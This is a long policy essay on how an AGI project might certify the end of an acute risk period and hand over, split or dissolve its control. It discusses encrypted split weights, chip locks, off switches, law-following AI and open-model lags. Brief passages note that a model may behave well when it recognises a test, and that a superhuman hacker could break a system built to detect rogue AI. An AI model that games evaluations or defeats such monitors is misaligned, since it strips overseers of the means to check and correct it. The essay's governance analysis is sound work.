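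Another approach is to test whether defences beat attacks. Health agencies and security laboratories independent of the project would, for example, stage attacks on power grids or measure whether they could produce a vaccine faster than an engineered disease would spread. They would record how many attacks succeeded and how much each side spent. But they could stage only the attacks that they or their AI had thought of, so good results might lead to a handover shortly before a more capable system found a new attack. Some attacks may also have no defence. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, in which case the world would never pass a test that required a defence against every attack.

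The project might instead wait until alignment methods are proven. In 2017 MIRI wanted developers to be able to explain what all the important computation in their system was doing, and to state and check every assumption behind their claim that it was safe. Independent researchers with full access to the model could test whether developers had met this standard. They could also train models with secret goals and see whether other researchers could find those goals using the new methods. The project might still certify the methods too early, because a model may behave well when it recognises the test, or a method may fail on the next, more capable system. If "proven" means mathematically guaranteed, the methods may never qualify. Passing would also show only that people know how to build safe AI, and a careless developer might still build unsafe AI.

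The last of the four tests is whether a monitoring body works. Auditors from several governments would check its staff, budget and access to data centres, and whether it caught violations they had planted. The best evidence would be that it had stopped something a powerful member wanted to do. A new body might have no such case for years and look effective only because nobody had challenged it. It might also depend on software that an AI could deceive. A commenter on Critch's second essay argued that any system able to detect rogue AI would have to be complex and take in data from unsafe computers, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. But a project that wanted to stay in power could refuse the body access so that it never passed.

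The odds of declaring the period over depend heavily on how the tests are combined. If each has a 70 percent chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all four are met is 24 percent, while the chance that at least one is met is 99 percent. A project that wants to keep control will ask for all four. A better rule might require detection and a working monitoring body, which other people need to take over safely, and treat progress on defence and alignment as reasons to relax the controls later.

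### A worked example

Even with a perfect test, somebody would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, because waiting has its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project succeeds in year 0 and prevents all AI catastrophes while it remains in control. Without its control, the risk of a catastrophe would be 10 percent in the first year and would halve every year as defences improve, regardless of when the project hands over. But each year the project stays in control adds a 2 percent chance that its control becomes entrenched, which we assume would be as bad as a catastrophe.

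The project should stay another year as long as the risk it would prevent is greater than the risk it would add. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 5 percent in year 1, 2.5 percent in year 2 and 1.25 percent in year 3. It falls below 2 percent in year 3, so handover is due then. Adding up the risks gives the same answer:

| Year of handover | Catastrophe risk that year | Catastrophe risk from then on | Entrenchment risk so far | Total |
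|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 6% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 1.25% | 8% | 9.25% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 0.63% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 0.31% | 12% | 12.3% |

(Simply adding the chances slightly overstates the totals.)

Suppose the project's leaders trust themselves and put the yearly chance of entrenchment at 0.2 percent. By the same reasoning, they wait until year 6, when the risk of catastrophe falls to 0.16 percent. If the true yearly chance of entrenchment is 2 percent, the three extra years avoid about 2 percentage points of catastrophe risk but add 6 points of entrenchment risk. The leaders can make this mistake even if they are honest about the outside danger.

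People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as entrenchment should wait until year 5. If the yearly risk stopped falling at 2.5 percent, a project following the rule would never hand over, even though after 35 years it would more likely than not have become entrenched.

The example assumes that the project's protection ends when it hands over. If the successor could continue the monitoring, the risk after handover might start at 1.5 percent instead of 10 percent, and handover would be due immediately. A project that says the world is still too dangerous for it to hand over should therefore have to explain why nobody else could provide that protection.

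### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to write a contract whose terms depend on the arrival of AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms later changed.

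The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This closely follows the wording of OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. The definition doesn't specify which jobs count, how to measure performance, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. In 2023 OpenAI said that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

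The companies added a financial test that year, according to documents The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024. Under this test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so meeting the test could take many years.

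Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they are a poor measure of whether a company has built AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from popular software that falls well short of AGI. It could also build AGI and earn very little, because competitors had pushed prices down or because it used the system for research. The reported wording also left room for argument, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, which someone would have had to forecast.

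The two companies also wanted different answers, because a declaration of AGI would give OpenAI freedom and end rights that Microsoft had paid for. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

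By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and its negotiations with Microsoft were the main obstacle. The deal they reached in October gave Microsoft a stake of about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion, and as Fortune (2025) reported, access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 even if it reached AGI. The original exclusion had largely gone. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) listed what still depended on the panel's verdict:

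- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft would also keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service until AGI.

The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide alone, but it could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

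In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they dropped both. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause no longer applied.

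The trigger lasted nearly seven years and never took effect. OpenAI and Microsoft kept revising it as their commercial needs changed, then replaced it with fixed dates and a cap. That was probably sensible for two companies that wanted to plan ahead. But OpenAI had said it was building AGI for the benefit of all humanity, and nobody outside the two companies had a vote on removing the clause. The parties to an AGI project could abandon a handover trigger just as easily unless changing it required someone else's consent.

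### The many ends of the Second World War

Governments have had trouble dating the end of an emergency even when the enemy signed a surrender. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in September. President Truman declared hostilities over on 31 December 1946, but noted that a state of war still existed. His declaration ended some wartime laws immediately and others six months later, and Congress ended many more in July 1947. The US state of war with Germany lasted until October 1951, and the one with Japan until the peace treaty took effect on 28 April 1952.

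Courts then had to decide which date applied to which law, and a war could be over under one law but not another. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the government deport a German as an enemy alien three years after Germany's surrender. The majority held that the president and Congress, not judges, decide when a war is over. But in *Lee v. Madigan* (1959), the Court ruled that June 1949 had been a "time of peace" under a law that limited when courts-martial could try people for murder.

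Using several dates was reasonable because the laws had different purposes. An AGI project's obligations could also fall due at different times. The project might have to publish its safety research as soon as others could use it, transfer control once a successor could guard the models, and let other developers resume work only after defences had improved. A dispute about the last remaining danger would then not delay the other obligations. But Ludecke's case shows that emergency powers can outlive an emergency by years if they last until politicians declare it over.

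### Who should certify

The project's leaders would know most about the danger, but they would be deciding when their own control ends. They should have to supply evidence but have no vote on whether the acute risk period is over. An expert panel could check that evidence if it had its own access to the models and could open an inquiry on its own initiative. The people who will receive control should appoint some of the panel's members, since experts who depend on the project for jobs or computing power may hesitate to contradict it.

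Experts can estimate the yearly risks in the worked example, but they have no special authority to say whether a catastrophe is five times as bad as entrenchment. In a national project, that judgement belongs to the legislature. In a coalition, the partner governments should share it, because one country's legislature could vote to keep a monopoly that benefits its own voters.

If the panel and the legislature both had to certify that the danger was over, the project would need to win over only one of them to stay in power. It would be safer to require both to certify every year that the danger continues. If either refused, a successor chosen in advance would take control, along with responsibility for guarding the models and watching for dangerous ones elsewhere. Like other sunset clauses, this rule could end the project too early. But if the successor is ready and the monitoring continues,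 an early handover should be easier to correct than a delay that lets the project become too powerful to remove.

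## Transferring control, and dividing it before success

Suppose a national AGI project has to hand control to a new council, and the legislature makes the council the legal owner of the model. At first, the same engineers will run the model in the same buildings, and it will still follow the project leaders' instructions. So the council will need the project's cooperation to use the model it owns.

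### What a successor needs to receive

In a transfer of control, the weights matter most. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the law could define possessing an AI agent as possessing its weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that, in some cases, whoever acquires the weights can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. But a council that received only the weights would still depend on the project.

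| What the council needs | What happens if the project keeps it |
|---|---|
| The model weights | The project can run or retrain the model itself |
| Encryption keys and passwords | The council has files it can't open, and the project can still get into its systems |
| The computing centres | The council has nowhere to run the model |
| The staff | Nobody at the council knows how to operate, test or repair it |
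| The right to change the model specification | The project decides whom later versions obey |
| Command over AI already deployed | Copies working in the army, banks and power stations still take the project's orders |

Unlike the US Army with its plutonium, an AI project could hand over everything in the table and still have a hidden copy of the weights. The council's taking the computing centres would at least make such a copy much less useful.

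*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger protection, in which the developer encrypts the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt and run them. If inspectors know where those chips are, they know where the model is running. The encryption would have to start before the project had an unencrypted copy to hide, so the project's partners would need to arrange it before success.

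### The design of "Intelsat for AGI"

The "Intelsat for AGI" plan that MacAskill wrote for Forethought divides control from the start, with nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

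The organisation would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Non-member countries that accepted the same limit would be "in good standing" and receive some equity and other benefits.

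Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. An American company's staff could therefore be running the organisation's model on American soil, which is the problem with legal title again. MacAskill adds three safeguards:

- The project encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them.
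- The leaders of every founding country have access to switches that shut down the data centres.
- The model specification forbids the AI to be loyal to any single person or country.

MacAskill thinks the United States might accept this because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to scarce chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply China instead. But in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea since writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment.

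### Who could win a vote

Votes depend on equity. Of every 100 shares, the United States holds 52, the other eight founders hold 15 between them, and countries in good standing share 10. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 in stages. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States can decide those alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company, setting limits on the model specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

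The United States appears to need partners for a major decision. But companies and individuals get no votes with their shares. If they bought all 23, only 77 shares would carry votes, and the United States would have 52/77, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two-thirds. If countries bought x of the 23 shares, the United States would still reach two-thirds alone as long as

52 / (77 + x) ≥ 2/3

This holds only if x is at most 1, so the United States would lose its two-thirds of the votes once countries had bought more than one share. But the sale happens in stages, so if unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with 67.5 percent whoever bought shares later. It could then settle the founding decisions before the other buyers arrived.

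The proposal is also unclear on whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10 shares. They are not members, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If those shares carry no votes, the American position is much stronger:

| Shares bought by countries, out of 23 | US vote if the reserved 10 shares count | US vote if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 77.6% |
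| 1 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 11 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 23 | 52.0% | 57.8% |

A second condition on major decisions, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, would restrain the United States. Each founder counts equally here, so New Zealand's consent matters as much as Japan's. The United States would need the consent of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a decision it wanted.

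MacAskill includes this condition in the table outlining his proposal but omits it from the draft treaty at the end, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The draft also leaves out the split weights and the off switches. These are probably oversights in a document he calls work in progress, but under the draft as written, the United States could amend the treaty alone from the start, and it could remove the ban on AI that is loyal to one country.

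With the founders' condition restored, deadlock becomes the greater danger. If countries bought all 23 shares and every share voted, the nine founders together would have 67 percent of the vote. If one founder dissented, the others could fall short of two-thirds and have to find votes elsewhere. The United States could also still block any major decision alone.

Deadlock also favours whoever runs the project day to day. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions, to make it more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic. The list of major decisions covers deploying a model but does not clearly cover using one inside the project for AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would probably begin. A two-thirds majority must approve the project's safety policy, so the other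 founders should insist that this policy cover internal use too.

### Splitting the keys

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. In practice, the project would encrypt the weights with a secret number, the key, and divide the key. Suppose the key is 7 and any two founders should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two founders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A founder with one point can't find the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. If six founders must agree, the project uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

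MacAskill's plan would divide the key to the model's weights among nine holders, any six of whom could unlock them together. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, but six partners could do it without the United States, which may make it harder to win support for the plan in Washington. Dividing the key makes a stored model harder to steal, because a thief would need six parts. But whoever creates the key could keep a copy, so the founders would have to generate it jointly or watch the process closely.

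Split keys protect a stored model much better than a running one, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it. Once six founders have agreed to decrypt them, the operator may be able to copy the weights or never switch the model off, and would then not need the founders' consent again.

The founders need shared model governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines as an arrangement in which nobody can train or run a model without every party's agreement. They could run the model inside a sealed part of a chip that releases nothing without all the parties' keys, though this was still hypothetical in 2024. They could also compute with data that stays encrypted throughout.

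In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed a method that might suit larger models, in which each party holds some of the weights and the parties run the model together. They tested how much training someone with only some of the weights would need to restore the model's original performance. Restoring it was harder for agents that had learned by trial and error in games than for image classifiers. The number of missing weights mattered less than their type and position in the network. They concluded that splitting might work where training is very expensive.

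An AGI project could apply this by having an internationally monitored data centre calculate one crucial layer of the model while ordinary data centres calculate the rest. The monitors could stop the model at any time by refusing to calculate their layer. But the experiments by Martic and colleagues are from 2018, on much smaller models, and they don't show which layer of an AGI would be hardest to replace.

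Another approach is to give every member a working copy of the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint project could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, and that these licensees could adapt the model and sell access to it. No member could then cut off the others. But each licensee could retrain its copy to be loyal to its own government, and a thief could steal the weights by breaking into any one licensee.

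### Seizing the data centres

The American army and police would be able to reach half the project's computing. MacAskill wants off switches because the United States might seize the data centres after creating AGI. But soldiers who seized one could keep foreign officials away from a switch inside it, or cut the cable to a switch abroad. For security, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the data centres used for training from outside networks, and points out that this rules out shutting them down remotely.

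Chips that stop unless several founders keep renewing permission, like those Scher and colleagues suggest for their treaty, would be harder to defeat. The founders could deliver a long series of dated permits to each chip by hand in advance, so it would not need an outside connection. But then they couldn't stop the chip until its permits ran out.

Any founder could use the switches by mistake or to win a concession. If each of the nine had a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be about 17 percent. Requiring three founders to act together would make such shutdowns much rarer, but the United States could then more easily prevent a shutdown by winning over a few of them.

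MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. He offers a milder version, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy that share. The threat to destroy chips would be serious while the project needed all of them for training, but after success the United States could lose its partners' half and still run a finished model on its own.

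The founders would also have to trust the locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each make a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. Neither would then have to trust a part that the other had made alone.

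They also recommend that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. This is a reasonable defence against secret training, which takes many chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which a sample of one in a thousand would miss 99.9 percent of the time. Spreading data centres across the founding countries therefore makes seizure less rewarding but creates more places where a model could be stolen.

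### When the project can train a new model

Split keys protect only the model they encrypt. The contractor's staff would still have the training code, much of the data and the experience of training the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original training took 100 days on all the project's computers. Training a replacement on the American half would take 200 days, or 20 if the AI had since helped its developers find a method that needed a tenth of the computing. With that method, if a country were willing to break the treaty, refusing to unlock the old model would delay it by only 20 days.

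Locks on the chips would protect the partners for longer, because the new training run would also need permission. Partners who rely on keys and locks would therefore have to watch the project's research on training methods as closely as they guard the weights.

### A board that can say no

A purely national project has no foreign partners to hold keys, but its legislature can still divide authority within it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a larger training run or a new internal use of AI. At set points, the developers would have to present evidence that going further was safe, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. One of those points would come before the project gives a model access to more systems, data or computing power. That vote could stop an AI from gaining control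 of the army or the power grid when nobody had decided that it should.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. If the AGI board followed that rule and needed four votes out of five, the president's party could never approve a step alone. Unlike the nuclear board, which can only make recommendations, the AGI board could forbid a step.

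The board is one of seven safety features in the proposal. The others would help it find out about danger in time:

- The developers report dangerous capabilities quickly, and staff can object without risking their jobs.
- Any worried employee can halt a training run, and a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
- One team audits the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
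- A separate office tracks foreign progress, so that the developers can't exaggerate it to justify going faster.
- A national laboratory develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
- The project limits how much authority and speed it gives to AI that does research.

The office that tracks foreign progress would also plan for a power grab by insiders, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But the board would have no say over how the government used its AI or whom it gave control to. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that its members do not become too powerful, and leaves the concentration of power to other work. A project could therefore pass every safety vote and still never hand over control. Congress could close this gap by requiring the project to submit a handover plan before its next large training run, when refusing would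 still set the project back.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A successor would have trouble taking command of AI already at work throughout an army and a civil service. Law-following AI might make this easier. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for but refuse illegal orders. Without such a rule, an agent is what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only to keep its master out of trouble.

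The article's main concern is governments' use of AI agents. Officials may obey the law because they fear prison or a lawsuit, but AI agents have no such fear. In one example, a prison warden stops a prisoner's medicine as a punishment, and the prisoner loses their eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI did the same, there might be nobody to sue. Because punishment after the event is too weak a deterrent, the article proposes testing AI agents before they take sensitive government posts and excluding those that don't reliably follow the law.

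If the law says that authority over an AGI project passes to a council on a certain date, law-following AI agents would stop obeying the old leaders on that date, even if the leaders refused to leave. The legal handover would therefore transfer some real power. For this to work, the agents would have to recognise the council's authority and check that orders came from it.

But the leaders and the council would probably disagree about what the law required. The *AI 2027* scenario, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI could stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That would deny both sides an automated army. Staying out is less practical for AI that runs hospitals or power stations, which would have to keep doing routine work while refusing to help either side. A multinational project would also have to settle which country's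 law its AI followed and which court would make the final ruling.

In August 2025 more than forty scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) record disagreement on how strictly AI should obey the law and on whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Strictness is disputed because people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when one person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

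These problems seem manageable for a handover, because an order from someone who has lost office is usually easier to judge than, say, negligence. Two other weaknesses are more serious. Leaders who control the legislature can change the law the AI follows, and leaders who still have the weights can retrain the AI. Law-following AI can therefore supplement split keys and locked chips but can't replace them.

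### A convention before it is too late

All these arrangements must be in place while other countries still have bargaining power, but governments may not take the problem seriously until AGI is close. MacAskill proposes deciding in advance when to negotiate. In the plan that Forethought summarises, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month once AI reached certain capability thresholds, and call an international convention to draft treaties. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests, would decide when AI had reached the thresholds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

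MacAskill wants the thresholds low enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the rest, so that refusing to supply equipment is still a real threat. But they should be high enough that politicians can see what is coming and delegates can use AI to help them think. Besides AI, the agenda would cover new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

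He expects that the United States would still make most of the final decisions, and acknowledges the objection that it might ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. He replies that it might choose to respect them anyway, and that the delegates could agree on ways to enforce them, such as moving all further development into a joint project. The second reply is much better, because split keys and locked chips would take effect before anyone had to rely on American goodwill.

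The one-month pause is the weakest part of the plan. MacAskill chose that length because he expects the leading country to be more than a month ahead, so it could pause without losing its lead. But the talks on Intelsat's permanent rules took 27 months, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that even a convincing prototype of the chip controls would take about 18 months of concentrated work. In a month, the convention could realistically adopt only what governments had already drafted, using chip controls that engineers had already built and tested.

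## Would dissolving the project restart a race or spread the technology?

Split keys, locked chips and a board with a veto all leave the AGI project in place. A legislature that trusted nobody with the only superintelligence might prefer to close the project, which it could do in several ways with very different results.

### Five ways to dissolve a project

| What happens to the project | Racing | Proliferation | Concentrated power |
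|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes its models | Probably resumes | Low until someone rebuilds them | Ends, perhaps briefly |
| It publishes its models | Continues from a higher level | Very high and irreversible | Shifts to whoever owns the most chips |
| It splits into competing firms | High between the firms | Higher, with more places to steal from | Falls, unless the same people own the firms |
| It gives copies to several states | High between the states | Higher, for the same reason | Falls between states, may rise within each |
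| It closes, but a monitoring body remains | Low while the body works | Low while the body works | Stays with the body |

Deleting the models would leave nobody with superintelligence, unless someone had kept a copy. But whoever rebuilt it first would gain the monopoly that the legislature had just ended, so several governments would have a strong reason to try.

Publishing the weights would end the monopoly for good. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that even a model useless for making weapons could help people do AI research. More groups could then work at the frontier, and governments would find it harder to coordinate a pause. Publication would still leave power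 uneven, because a government with a million chips could run far more copies than a university with a hundred.

Splitting the project into firms would bring back competition but might not spread ownership more widely. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, Standard's shareholders received stock in each of the 34 resulting companies, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. To avoid the same result, a legislature would also have to give the firms different owners.

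The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is a precedent for giving copies of an AGI to several states, because it left nuclear weapons in four countries. The United States thought one nuclear successor was safer than four, so it worked to have all the weapons moved to Russia. The last warheads left Belarus in 1996. Ukraine gave up the weapons on its soil in return for assurances about its borders, which Russia broke in 2014. A state that received a copy of an AGI would remember Ukraine's experience if others later asked for the copy back.

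### The argument against dissolving

The argument for keeping the project has three premises:

1. Closing an organisation does not erase what its staff and its rivals know.
2. Other developers are close behind and would soon reach the same level.
3. Once the project has gone, nobody can stop them.

Dissolution would therefore pass the lead to whoever was least willing to stop. Scher and colleagues reasoned similarly about pauses in 2025, estimating that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

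The argument also assumes that keeping the project would prevent a race, which the history of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt. The United States kept its bombs, but the Soviet Union still raced to build its own, partly because it feared an American monopoly, and tested one in August 1949. An AGI project could prevent a race only if its advantage were much larger and it were willing to use that advantage.

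### What survives when a weapons programme closes

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the wartime research chiefs, warned in 1944 that the American lead in nuclear weapons might last only three or four years. General Groves expected it to last up to twenty. Bush and Conant were closer, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the American design, which historians usually think saved it a year or two. Soviet scientists also gained from simply knowing that a bomb would work, and from an official American account of the project published days after the attack on Hiroshima.

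People who leave a project can remember much of what they learned there. After the United States stopped sharing most of its nuclear research, William Penney and several colleagues who had worked at Los Alamos drew on what they remembered to design Britain's first bomb.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists earned very little or went unpaid. In 1992, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began paying these scientists for civilian research in 1994. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less likely to consider it.

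The mass departure that Western governments feared never happened, though the grants may not be the only reason. In 2007 the US Congress's auditors found that more than half of about 6,450 scientists on a similar American programme's projects had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Even a few experts may be enough to spread a technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2011 that a foreign specialist who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme had apparently helped Iran with explosives research.

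South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Workers dismantled six bombs and an unfinished seventh, melted down the uranium and destroyed the blueprints. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and inspectors then checked the remaining uranium against the enrichment plant's records.

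No race followed when South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons. But it had no nuclear rival nearby, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and a treaty with inspectors already existed. An AGI project in a tense world would have none of these advantages unless someone arranged them first. Some of South Africa's expertise also spread. In 2007 a South African court convicted an engineer of helping to make enrichment equipment for Libya. The engineer's company had supplied South Africa's old enrichment programme.

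Knowledge does fade eventually. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons design depends on judgement that people learn on the job, so the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if the designers retired without successors. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake a secret warhead material called Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the people who knew the process had left.

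Knowledge took decades to fade in these cases, and AI knowledge probably spreads faster. Training code is easy to copy, and an engineer could join a rival the week after the project closed. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers, which suggests that even a description of a company's methods can help its competitors. The premise about knowledge therefore seems sound for the months and years that matter here.

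### How far behind the others are

A new race would depend on the leading rival laboratories, while proliferation depends more on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lags could be longer.

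The lag in hacking ability matters more for security, and it seems somewhat longer. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, finds a similar lag for a different model. In AISI's later tests on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights came out five months later, in November.

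These lags describe companies that compete, publish research and sell access to their models. Others are close behind today, but a secretive single project might be much further ahead. If its lead were several years, a legislature would have time to build something to replace the project.

### What a six-month lag amounts to

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

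2^(L / 3.6)

A six-month lag gives 2^1.67, or about 3.2, and a year gives 2^3.33, or about 10. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so the followers' time horizons would be roughly as follows:

| Lag | Factor | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open-weight model) | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 177 days (best American open-weight model) | 3.1 | 9 hours |
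| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The rows for open-weight models are rough, because Raschka measured the lags on a different set of tests.

Suppose the leading project closes and deletes its models while a rival is six months behind. At the current pace, the rival would reach the project's last level in six months. It might take longer without the leader's products to learn from. If the time horizon of the rival's models doubled only every 5.5 months, closing a 3.2-fold gap would take about nine months. If the rival's own AI sped up research so that the time horizon doubled every 1.8 months, closing the gap would take about three months.

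Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks evidence from Anthropic makes it moderately more likely that progress will accelerate once AI research is fully automated, but still thinks a shortage of computing power could prevent this. If progress does accelerate, assuming a constant doubling time would underestimate how quickly rivals could catch up.

Even the present doubling time is uncertain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, or a factor of 1.74 in task length, which implies a doubling time of 5.5 months. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that different assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that the time horizons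 themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied every model's time horizon by the same amount would not change the ratio between two models, so the factors in the table are more reliable than the hours.

Time horizons also leave out much of what would decide a race:

- **Difficulty.** A tenfold lead doesn't always mean the same thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
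- **Judgement.** METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research may be where a leader's advantage is greatest or where it has none.
- **Reliability.** Succeeding half the time is not enough for most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.
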